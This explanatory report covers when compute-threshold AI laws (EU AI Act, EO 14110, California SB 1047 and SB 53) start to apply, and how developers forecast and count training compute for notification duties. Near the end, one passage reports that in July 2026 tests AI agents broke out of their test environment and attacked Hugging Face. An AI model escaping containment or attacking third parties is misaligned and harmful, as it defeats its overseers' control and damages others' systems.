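# Planned versus Achieved Compute: When AI Laws Based on Training Compute Start to Apply

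## What does it mean for a law to take effect at a certain amount of training compute?

Several governments have passed or proposed AI laws that apply only to models whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, which policy researchers call a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set it ten times higher, at 10^26. California's legislators also used 10^26 in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (ZwillGen), and in SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

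When a developer has to act depends on more than the compute threshold. A company knows roughly how much compute a model will need well before it has used that much, and it may continue training the model after customers have begun using it. Some duties in these four texts apply while the training run is still planned, and others apply only once the model is released.

### Training compute and how to count it

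Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, as it processes its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions.

FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, illustrate the difference with one Nvidia A100, a chip for training AI models. The chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so a week of work at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips would need a little over five weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach the American threshold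 of 10^26. Real runs take longer because chips seldom sustain their rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. They regard the chip rental price they used as optimistic, and they leave out staff and experiments.

Legal thresholds can also depend on computing speed. Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting requirement for computing clusters above a certain capacity per second, whatever the owner trained on them.

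Developers usually train a model in two phases. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the first, pre-training, as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. The second, post-training, includes fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs.

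Whether post-training counts towards the threshold affects when a model crosses it. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. Other companies also fine-tune the same model many times, and recounting the compute for every version would be a heavy burden.

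Lawmakers, by contrast, chose a broader count. The recitals of the AI Act, which explain its articles, include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total, and California's SB 53 (2025) counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Expert advice has since shifted toward a broader count too. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre co-written by Heim, recommends counting by default all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates in a deployed model. It adds that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

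If a law counts only pre-training compute, the total stops growing when the large run ends. If it counts training compute cumulatively, the total can pass the threshold months later, during post-training or an update to a model already on sale.

### Why lawmakers chose compute as a first filter

The lawmakers behind these texts were mainly worried about large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Ideally, they would regulate models based on how dangerous the models are. Heim and Koessler argue for using compute because it is hard to do this early enough to be useful.

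Choosing a measure for a legal threshold involves a trade-off between how easy it is to take and how closely it tracks risk. Tests of what a model can do track risk more closely, but they are expensive and can't be run until there is a model to test. Users can't be counted until release. Training compute is a much cruder guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before training and calculate it before release. Companies also have commercial reasons to estimate it accurately, because training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars.

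Heim and Koessler conclude from this that compute should serve as an "initial filter". A developer that crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results of the tests and assessment, rather than the compute figure, should then determine which safeguards the developer must keep. Heim and Koessler make an exception for a few precautions that make sense only if taken early. For example, a developer that expects a very large run can tighten its security before training begins, when there is no finished model to steal.

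Regulators in other fields already use thresholds this way. Heim and Koessler point to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess systemic risks.

Developers can forecast capabilities as well as compute, and the Commission allows a company that disputes its model's classification to submit forecast benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses. Scaling analyses extrapolate from the observed relation between a model's performance and its size, data and compute, so these forecasts largely depend on planned compute anyway. They are also harder for outsiders to check than the amount of compute used, which cloud providers can verify without seeing the model's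 design or data.

The weaker point in the argument is the link between compute and capability. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, and Erben and colleagues report that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened as training methods have changed. If it keeps weakening, compute will still be available early, but a compute threshold will pick out the wrong models more often.

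California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider to what extent a person can tell, before starting to train or deploy a model, whether the law will apply, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible".

### The life of a model

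A large model passes through roughly seven stages: budget, design, pre-training, post-training, internal use, release and later updates. A developer can know different things about the model's compute at different stages.

At the budget stage, the company reserves chips and money. Recital 112 of the AI Act cites this "upfront allocation of compute resources" as the reason developers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. No training has happened yet, so the only figure is planned compute. The plan becomes more exact at the design stage, when engineers carry out smaller experimental runs and settle the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The compute of the main run is typically proportional to the product of those two numbers.

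Achieved compute begins to accumulate in pre-training. The Commission treats the start of the large pre-training run as the beginning of the model's lifecycle. From then on, the developer has a running total and a forecast of the final total, and the gap between them should narrow as the run proceeds. Post-training adds to the total, sometimes by an amount the developer had not fixed when it set the compute budget.

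Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it. Their engineers may use it to write code or run experiments, for example. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have attached duties to such internal use unless it was only for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance.

In the AI Act, the term for release is "placing on the market", which means a provider making the model available on the EU market for the first time. The term in SB 53 is "deploy", which means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access primarily to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment under SB 53, so outside testers can work with a model that its maker has not yet deployed.

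When a developer trains its own released model further, the Commission regards the result as the same model, and the compute from before and after release belongs to one lifecycle. The stages of that lifecycle also overlap. For example, staff may use an early version while post-training continues. Erben and colleagues observe that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

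### Coverage, trigger and evidence

Saying that a law "applies at 10^26" combines three separate issues. Coverage is whether the law applies to a given developer or model. A trigger is the event that makes a particular duty due, such as the start of training or the model's release. Evidence is the compute figure a duty is based on, which may be a planned amount, a running total or a final count.

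Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has begun to train a model for which it "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. The law can therefore cover a company whose training run is only 1% complete, because the company plans to exceed the threshold. The company must publish a report about the model at deployment, and by then it can calculate the compute it actually used. Further duties apply to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

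In the EU, a developer may have to notify the European Commission about a systemic-risk model before the model is classified as one. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (Commission's consolidated text), a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though the provider may try to rebut this. The Commission's interpretation, which does not bind the courts, is that the model becomes a systemic-risk model as soon as it meets that condition. But *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the requirement is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". A developer that calculates before pre-training that its model will end at 3 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore notify based on that plan, even though the model will pass the threshold only partway through the run.

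SB 1047 had a similar gap between its definition and its duties. It defined a covered model partly as one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which refers to completed training, yet the first duties applied before training began. At that point no model could have met the definition, so a developer could have identified a covered model only from its own plan. The bill was explicit about timing for the second half of the test, a compute cost above $100 million, which the developer was to calculate using average cloud prices at the start of training.

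### The four texts side by side

The table gives each text's threshold and legal status, and when the first duty tied to that threshold is due.

| Law | Threshold | Status | When the first duty falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | In force; duties for these models since 2 August 2025, Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Within two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will |
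| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | While the company is planning or carrying out the model's development |
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute cost | Never law; Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | Before initial training begins |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | In force since 1 January 2026 | For large developers, a published safety framework, with no link to a release; for each new model, a report before or at deployment |

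Two of the entries in the last column are more complicated than a single date. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report "ongoing or planned activities", as Heim and Koessler summarise it, so the duty applied to activities and plans that could last for months. SB 53 needs two entries because a large developer's framework describes how the company manages catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. A company must publish one if it is a large frontier developer, which it can become on the day it starts a training run planned to use enough compute. A smaller frontier developer does not have to publish a framework. Apart from incident reports and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its main duty under these provisions begins when it deploys a model.

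## How early, and how accurately, can a developer know a model's training compute?

Any duty that begins before training ends depends on a forecast of the model's total training compute. A company may have to make this forecast under both the EU's notification duty and California's definition of a frontier developer.

### Six points at which a developer learns more

Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre gives the most detailed account of when a developer could make that estimate. It divides the development of a large model into six "knowledge points", each with a typical time. AI companies keep most of their schedules private, so the study relies on limited public data and informal conversations with company employees. Erben and colleagues warn that the timings can vary considerably between organisations.

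| Knowledge point | Typical time | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying a regulator then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, an approximate parameter count, the most compute it could have available | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | The architecture, a rough parameter count, the amount of training data, a preliminary plan | Substantial uncertainty about compute |
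| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | An architecture and training settings that it has tested on a smaller scale | Some uncertainty; the method may still change |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration, the chips it has committed, the training pipeline | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | The first measurements of actual use | The developer has already committed major resources |
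| Completion | After the full run, typically 2–6 months | The final figure | Too late for preventive action |

At the first point, the developer mostly knows an upper limit. A company whose chips could not perform 10^26 operations in a year can be fairly sure that its next model will stay below that number, since few people expect a single training run to last longer than a year. The limit is much less informative for a company with a larger cluster, because final training runs may use only a small part of its capacity. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, with the rest going to training runs and serving users.

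The estimate improves most during the scaling experiments, when the developer can start to base it partly on measurements. These smaller trial runs show how fast the developer's software runs on its chips and how the model's performance changes with size.

Erben and colleagues prefer the fourth point, resource commitment, as the moment to notify a regulator, because the developer has a high-confidence estimate by then and has not yet used most of the compute. The developer could report the number and type of chips assigned to each phase, their expected efficiency, the size of the dataset, the assumed rate of hardware failure, and the shortest and longest expected training times. It could not yet test the model for risks, so Erben and colleagues propose notification in tiers, with a first notice when the developer finalises its compute allocation, a more detailed submission when training is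 complete, and another once the model is in its final form.

The study is inconsistent about how much warning the first notice would give. Its table puts resource commitment between a few days and two weeks before training. Its summary says developers would typically be certain enough one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, and its tiered proposal assumes that companies finalise their compute allocation three to four weeks before. The longest of these lead times falls within the period of scaling experiments, when the table still shows some uncertainty. The difference matters because the EU gives developers two weeks to notify. A developer that becomes certain three weeks before training would have to notify before the run starts, but with only three days' lead time it could notify after the run has begun.

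All of these timings are for knowing the amount of compute, but a developer can often be certain much earlier that a model will cross a threshold. If it plans to use 5 × 10^26 operations, it could overestimate by a factor of four and still exceed 10^26. If it plans to use 1.05 × 10^26, it may not know until the last days of training whether the model will exceed 10^26.

### Estimating from the hardware

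There are two common ways to estimate training compute. The first starts from the chips. The European Commission gives the formula in its guidelines as

C = N × L × H × U,

where C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average.

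Suppose a developer plans to use 40,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100 using 16-bit numbers. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so at full speed the chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. With 30% utilisation, the total would be about 1.04 × 10^26, just above the American threshold.

The developer chooses the number of chips and how many days they run, and the manufacturer publishes their peak speed, but utilisation is uncertain. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data to move through memory, for signals from other chips, or for an earlier step of the calculation to finish. The same plan gives 0.86 × 10^26 operations at 25% utilisation and 1.21 × 10^26 at 35%, and it crosses the threshold at about 29%.

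Published ranges for utilisation are wider than that. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, and at that rate this plan would come to 1.73 × 10^26. A developer that has trained a similar model on similar chips can use its own records instead of a general range.

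The number format also affects training compute, because halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the developer in this example switched to 8-bit numbers late in its planning, the same chips could perform up to twice as many operations in the same hundred days.

### Estimating from the model and its data

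The second method ignores the chips and counts the operations that the model itself requires. For large language models of the usual design, the Commission gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or pieces of words into which developers split text.

The six comes from adding the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In the backward pass, the software works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four. A model with 10^12 parameters and 1.7 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations.

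The formula counts only active parameters. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through a small part of the network, so a model with several trillion parameters could have only 10^12 active ones. The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. This difference of about 6% matters mainly when a model is close to a threshold. A model at 0.96 × 10^26 by the short formula would probably exceed 10^26 by the detailed calculation.

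The second method has an advantage early on because it doesn't depend on utilisation. Once a developer has settled the model's size and the amount of data, it can calculate the compute, provided that it then trains as planned. A mistake about utilisation changes the total only if the run's length is fixed. If the developer processes all 1.7 × 10^13 tokens at 25% utilisation, the run in the example takes about 118 days and uses the same compute. If the run has to end after 100 days to meet a release date, the model is trained on fewer tokens and its compute stays under the threshold.

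Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models in Epoch AI's database and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a wide spread. These estimates relied on published details, so a developer with complete records should do better. Even so, a gap of that size could put one estimate at 0.85 × 10^26 and the other at 1.19 × 10^26. For regulatory purposes, Erben and colleagues recommend reporting both estimates and using their geometric mean, which here would be just over 10^26.

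Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method if regulators must choose one method, because it is simple, works for any training technique, and requires developers to reveal less about the model's design. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because then it doesn't have to guess utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Measuring Training Compute* describes this model-based calculation as more precise. The Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, suggests that companies could use the hardware method for a first assessment and do the model-based calculation if the result warrants it. The Commission leaves the choice to the developer.

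### Which operations count

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates its parameters. This includes the compute for generating synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model), unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count evaluations, exploratory research, or failed experiments in generating data. It can also leave out the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning; recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation to save memory; and the training of a parent model in distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one.

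The Frontier Model Forum would also exclude recomputation and discarded branches (versions of a model that the developer abandons). It would accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that such exclusions would let developers leave a substantial part of their work uncounted. They want developers to count all the technical resources they use on the way to the final system, except those that are freely available or used for activities that only reduce risks to society.

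Casper and colleagues worry most about distillation. A company could train a very large model, use its outputs to train a much smaller one, and report only the smaller model's compute. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting the larger model, but the final guidelines exclude the compute used to train it. They still count the compute used to run it to generate private training data.

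The broader count would probably be harder to forecast. A developer knows the planned length of its main run weeks in advance, but it can't know how many branches it will abandon. Casper and colleagues also concede that some basic research is hard to assign to any one model. They would allow reasonable estimates where precise figures are impractical, and require an itemised report in which the developer justifies each estimate and exemption.

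### What a 30% margin means near a threshold

For the EU count, the Commission lets a developer use any method to estimate training compute if, in the developer's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The Commission allows this margin because precise estimates can be difficult, for example before training is complete. The developer should also document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

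Near the threshold, this margin makes it unclear which side a model is on. If a developer reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth below the EU's threshold of 10^25, its estimate meets the Commission's standard as long as the true total is between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25, so the model could be over the threshold. Similarly, a developer that reports 1.2 × 10^25 could have a true total of 8.4 × 10^24. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 is compatible with a true total on either side. The margin applies to the estimate and does not change the threshold, so a developer can meet the accuracy standard and still be wrong about whether its model exceeds 10^25.

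A 30% margin is also fairly strict for a forecast based on hardware. If the developer in the earlier example assumes 30% utilisation and gets everything else right, its estimate stays within the margin only when the true utilisation is between 21% and 39%. The general range of 20–60% is wider, so the developer would need measurements from its scaling experiments or an earlier run to be confident that its estimate is accurate enough.

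### Why forecasts miss

Hardware failures seem to have little effect on a run's total compute, though they are the most obvious reason for a run to depart from its plan. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes. While Meta was training Llama 3, a chip failed roughly every three hours. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

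Training compute may be harder to predict on a new kind of infrastructure. In *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying the company had to spread training over several clusters because no single one had enough compute. OpenAI's utilisation on one cluster was presumably a weaker guide to utilisation across several.

A developer can also end a run early, perhaps because the model has stopped improving or a competitor has released a better one, or extend it because the model is still improving. In the hardware example, the chips perform about 10^24 operations a day, and the total passes 10^26 on the 97th day of 100. Stopping four days early would keep the model just below the threshold. A run planned for 95 days and extended by three would put the model above it.

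Reinforcement learning is a larger and newer source of error. When post-training usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, a developer could forecast the pre-training run and ignore the rest. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), researchers found ways around September 2024 to make much more reinforcement learning worthwhile, which led to "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

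A more recent figure is similar. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy use and environmental impact of building language models, reports that reinforcement learning alone took about 1.4 million GPU hours (hours of work by one chip), or 17% of the total, excluding the generation of training data in advance. The share in FLOP could differ somewhat, because chip utilisation may vary between phases. The study covers one development pipeline, and it describes the resources used in post-training as generally under-reported. It predicts that the share will grow, because models are producing longer chains of reasoning and developers increasingly train them to use tools over many steps.

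A 17% share can determine whether a model crosses a threshold, and that share may change quickly between the plan and the run. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, though it doubted in 2025 that such growth could last much more than another year. A company that set aside 2% of its compute for post-training and kept pace with that trend would need about 20% four months later.

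Papers also use different formulas for the compute of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and then trains on them. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for writing each token and six for training on it, for a total of eight, compared with six in the usual formula. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds a pass through a reference model, a separate copy that serves as a baseline, which brings the total to ten.

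The choice of factor can matter near a threshold. Suppose a model with 10^12 active parameters trains on 1.45 × 10^13 tokens in pre-training and another 2 × 10^12 in reinforcement learning. With a factor of 6 throughout, the total is 0.99 × 10^26 operations. Using 8 for the reinforcement learning raises it to 1.03 × 10^26, and using 10 raises it to 1.07 × 10^26. The Commission's general rule seems to include the compute used to generate the answers, since the model learns from them, but the guidelines give only the factor of 6, which they describe as an approximation for some models. Erben and colleagues would also count the reference model's pass, because its output is of no use for training any other model.

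Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer uses a model with 2 × 10^12 active parameters to generate 10^13 tokens. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, so this uses 4 × 10^25 operations. If the developer keeps a tenth of the tokens and trains a model with 10^12 parameters on them, training uses only 6 × 10^24. Most of the compute goes into generation, and the developer can't know exactly how much it will need until it sees how many samples are good enough to keep. If it expected to keep a fifth but could keep only a tenth, it would have to generate twice as many tokens as planned.

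Companies sometimes change strategy. The training compute of OpenAI's GPT models had grown roughly 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

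Epoch AI attributes this to better returns from new post-training techniques. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could achieve the same performance after only $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data, and was under competitive pressure to release something soon. Epoch AI also suggests that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build a model called GPT-5.

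The figures are uncertain because Epoch AI estimates them from outside the company. Its database puts even the GPT-4 estimate in a category where the true value could be about 31 times higher or lower. The GPT-5 case is also weak evidence against developers' own forecasts, since OpenAI may have known the model's compute quite precisely by the time it began training. But it does suggest that a plan made at the infrastructure stage, three to twelve months ahead, could be wrong by a large factor if the company finds a way to get the same result with less compute. Epoch AI expected the drop from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

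The boundaries between phases are becoming less clear as well. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes experiments in which additional text, called "midtraining" data, is mixed partly into pre-training and partly into reinforcement learning. Repeating that data in either phase takes more compute, so two runs with the same number of reinforcement-learning updates can differ in total compute. A developer that trained this way would also have to forecast how often it would reuse the data.

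Erben and colleagues foresee two further difficulties for their six points. When a company adds a large amount of post-training to an existing model, it can skip the architectural design and perhaps some of the scaling experiments, so it has less time between deciding to do this and crossing the threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP needs only another 10^25 to reach 10^26. They suggest that the developer should notify once it is reasonably certain that the original and added compute will together exceed the threshold.

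The other difficulty is continuous training, in which a developer keeps updating a model, so there is no single moment of commitment. They suggest that notice could be due when the developer commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a defined period, but they don't say how long that period should be.

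## When does the EU AI Act require notice of a model that will cross the threshold?

In the EU, a developer's forecast of its training compute can start a legal deadline. Article 52 of the AI Act gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the European Commission after the requirement is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Article 52 is unchanged in the Commission's consolidated text after the amendments of July 2026.

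Strictly, the requirement in Article 52 is the condition set in Article 51, that the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. A developer might therefore argue that its two-week notice period has not begun, because it knows how much compute its model will use but not how capable the model will be.

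*Recital 112* largely answers that argument. It ties the notice to when it becomes known that a model will meet "the requirements that lead to the presumption", and describes this as especially relevant to the FLOP threshold. Unless the Commission adopts other indicators, in practice only a compute figure can start the two-week notice period. A separate compute threshold applies to companies that modify another company's systemic-risk model.

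### "Known" and "foreseeable"

Some summaries of Article 52 state the notice standard more loosely than the article does. According to the AI-generated summary in *Art. 52 AI Act*, a reprint of the article by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, providers must notify within two weeks of "reaching or foreseeably reaching the threshold". Under the European Commission's guidelines, which are also looser than the article, a provider may have to notify before training is complete if it "can reasonably foresee" that the requirement is "reasonably likely to be met".

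The wording makes little difference for a developer that has committed its chips to a run far above the threshold. The standards lead to different results when the planned run is close to the threshold or far in the future.

Suppose a developer plans 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and has not decided how much reinforcement learning to add. Its engineers think there is a 60% chance that the total will exceed 10^25. The developer doesn't know that it will, so under the article's wording the two weeks begin only when it settles the post-training budget, perhaps months later. But a regulator could well call a 60% chance "reasonably likely", in which case the two weeks have already begun.

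A company that orders chips a year ahead for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP can foresee crossing the threshold. It is less clear that the company knows it will cross, because it may still cancel the run or change the design. The Commission sets the start of the large pre-training run as the latest date for making the estimate, but it sets no earliest date. Taken literally, "foresee" could therefore require notice when the company orders the chips, even though its figures are least reliable then.

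The choice of word also affects what the Commission would have to prove. To show that a company knew it would cross the threshold, the Commission would need evidence of what people inside the company had concluded. The article doesn't specify whose knowledge counts, so an engineer's spreadsheet might be enough, or management might have to approve the plan first. Foreseeability is easier to prove from outside evidence, such as chip reservations. It also removes any advantage in not doing the calculation. A company that never estimated its compute could claim it didn't know the total, but it could hardly call the total unforeseeable after reserving enough chips for ten times the threshold.

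Both readings have some support in the Act. A company facing a fine could point out that the article itself uses the word "known" and that the Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts. But the reason given in Recital 112 is that providers "are able to know" before training ends, which covers what a provider could find out as well as what it has found out. The most defensible position is probably in between, with the two weeks starting when a provider that had made a competent estimate would know that its model will cross the threshold. That would allow the developer with the 60% chance to wait, but not the company that avoided the calculation.

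### Estimate, notify, monitor

The Commission approved its guidelines in July 2025 and has since published them in all 24 official EU languages. It will base its enforcement on them, so in practice they are the rule for most companies.

The European Commission asks providers to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider should notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most. If it is below, the provider should closely monitor the model's actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of its lifecycle.

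Because the Commission counts expected compute, a change of plan can start the two-week notice period well before the running total reaches the threshold. Suppose a developer estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP and starts training without notifying. Halfway through, it decides to extend the run, which raises its forecast to 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. It should notify the Commission within two weeks of that decision, although training has used only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP so far.

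The Commission expects providers to give the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and to explain how they made the estimate, including any approximations. The Commission allows a 30% margin, so a reported 2.3 × 10^25 is consistent with a true figure from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25, and the second digit adds little information. Providers send the notice through EU SEND, the secure submission platform named in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

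This is much less than the chip and schedule details that Erben and colleagues proposed for a first notice. The Commission's list covers only what the notice should contain "in particular", so the Commission could ask for more. But a provider that sends the minimum gives the Commission a number and a method, with no date for the start of training or for release.

The wording of Article 52 is also awkward for early notices, because the provider must supply the information necessary to show that the requirement "has been met", and nobody can show that for a run that has not started. The Commission avoids this problem by accepting an estimate of the compute, along with the method used to make it.

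The Act is also unclear on whether training after release counts toward the threshold. Recital 111, which explains how to count cumulative compute, refers to activities that enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", but the Commission expects monitoring to continue after release. If a provider released a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later used 2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the Commission would expect a notice. The provider could cite the recital to argue that none was required, but Article 51 refers to the cumulative computation used for training and sets no cut-off at release.

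### Can the duty apply before there is a model?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, in Article 3(63), leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 2(8) also puts them outside the Act's scope. A provider is someone who places a model on the market. On a strict reading, a developer that is planning a training run therefore has no general-purpose AI model and is not yet a provider. But the notice deadline in Article 52 can expire before the run is finished.

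One way to reconcile the provisions is to require early notice only for models already on the market. "It will be met" would then refer to a released model that further training is about to push past 10^25 FLOP. This respects the exclusion, but the early deadline would rarely apply, since developers usually complete most of a model's training before they release it. Recital 112 also counts against this reading, because its stated reason for early notice is that companies allocate compute upfront.

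Another approach is to read the exclusion as depending on how a company uses a model. On this reading, the exclusion covers an experimental model that researchers build to test an idea, but not a model that a company trains to sell. The wording of the exclusion weakens this reading, because "development" seems to describe training a product.

The European Commission seems to require notice once a company plans to train a systemic-risk model and intends to place it on the market. The transition section of its guidelines covers companies that on 2 August 2025 were still only planning to train such a model "with a view to placing the model on the market". The Commission expected them to notify within two weeks of that date. A developer that meant to keep a model for internal use would fall outside this description and could argue that it need not give notice until it decides to release the model.

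Safety incidents in 2026 also raised the question of whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers held that it does not. During internal tests that July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic reported similar cases. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied to the lawyers' argument that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exemption for pre-market testing does not extend to tests under real-world conditions, which may help the Commission's case.

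The official's answer is hard to reconcile with the guidelines if it applies to every duty, because a developer would then have to notify the Commission before training a model but would owe it nothing while testing the trained model. The two are compatible if notification is a special duty that Article 52 expressly places before release, while the duties to test and secure the model depend on the general definition. The official was answering a question about incidents and may not have been thinking of notification. No court seems to have ruled on the point yet.

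### Which duties follow the notice, and when

Notifying the Commission does not make a model a systemic-risk model. The European Commission interprets the duties in Article 55 as applying only once the model itself meets the condition. The provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattacks.

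The table shows how this works for a developer that plans 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, assuming that it uses compute at a constant rate and intends to sell the model in the EU.

| Time | Event | Effect on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | The developer estimates 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Notice is due within two weeks |
| Day 0 | The large pre-training run starts | The model's lifecycle begins |
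| Day 30 | The running total passes 10^25 FLOP | The model becomes a systemic-risk model and Article 55 applies |
| Release in the EU | The developer places the model on the market | Technical documentation and a public summary of the training content must be ready |
| After release | The developer updates the model | Risk assessment, incident reporting and updates to the documentation continue |

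The Commission's guidelines are inconsistent about whether the Article 55 duties apply between day 0 and day 30. Under one passage, the duties start when the model meets the condition. Under another, the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle, which includes those 30 days. On a strict view, the developer in the example has no duties under Article 55 for the first 30 days. But if it started its risk assessment on day 30, it would have trouble showing that it had covered the whole lifecycle. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, encourages companies to cooperate with it informally during training, which may be how it expects to address risk in those 30 days.

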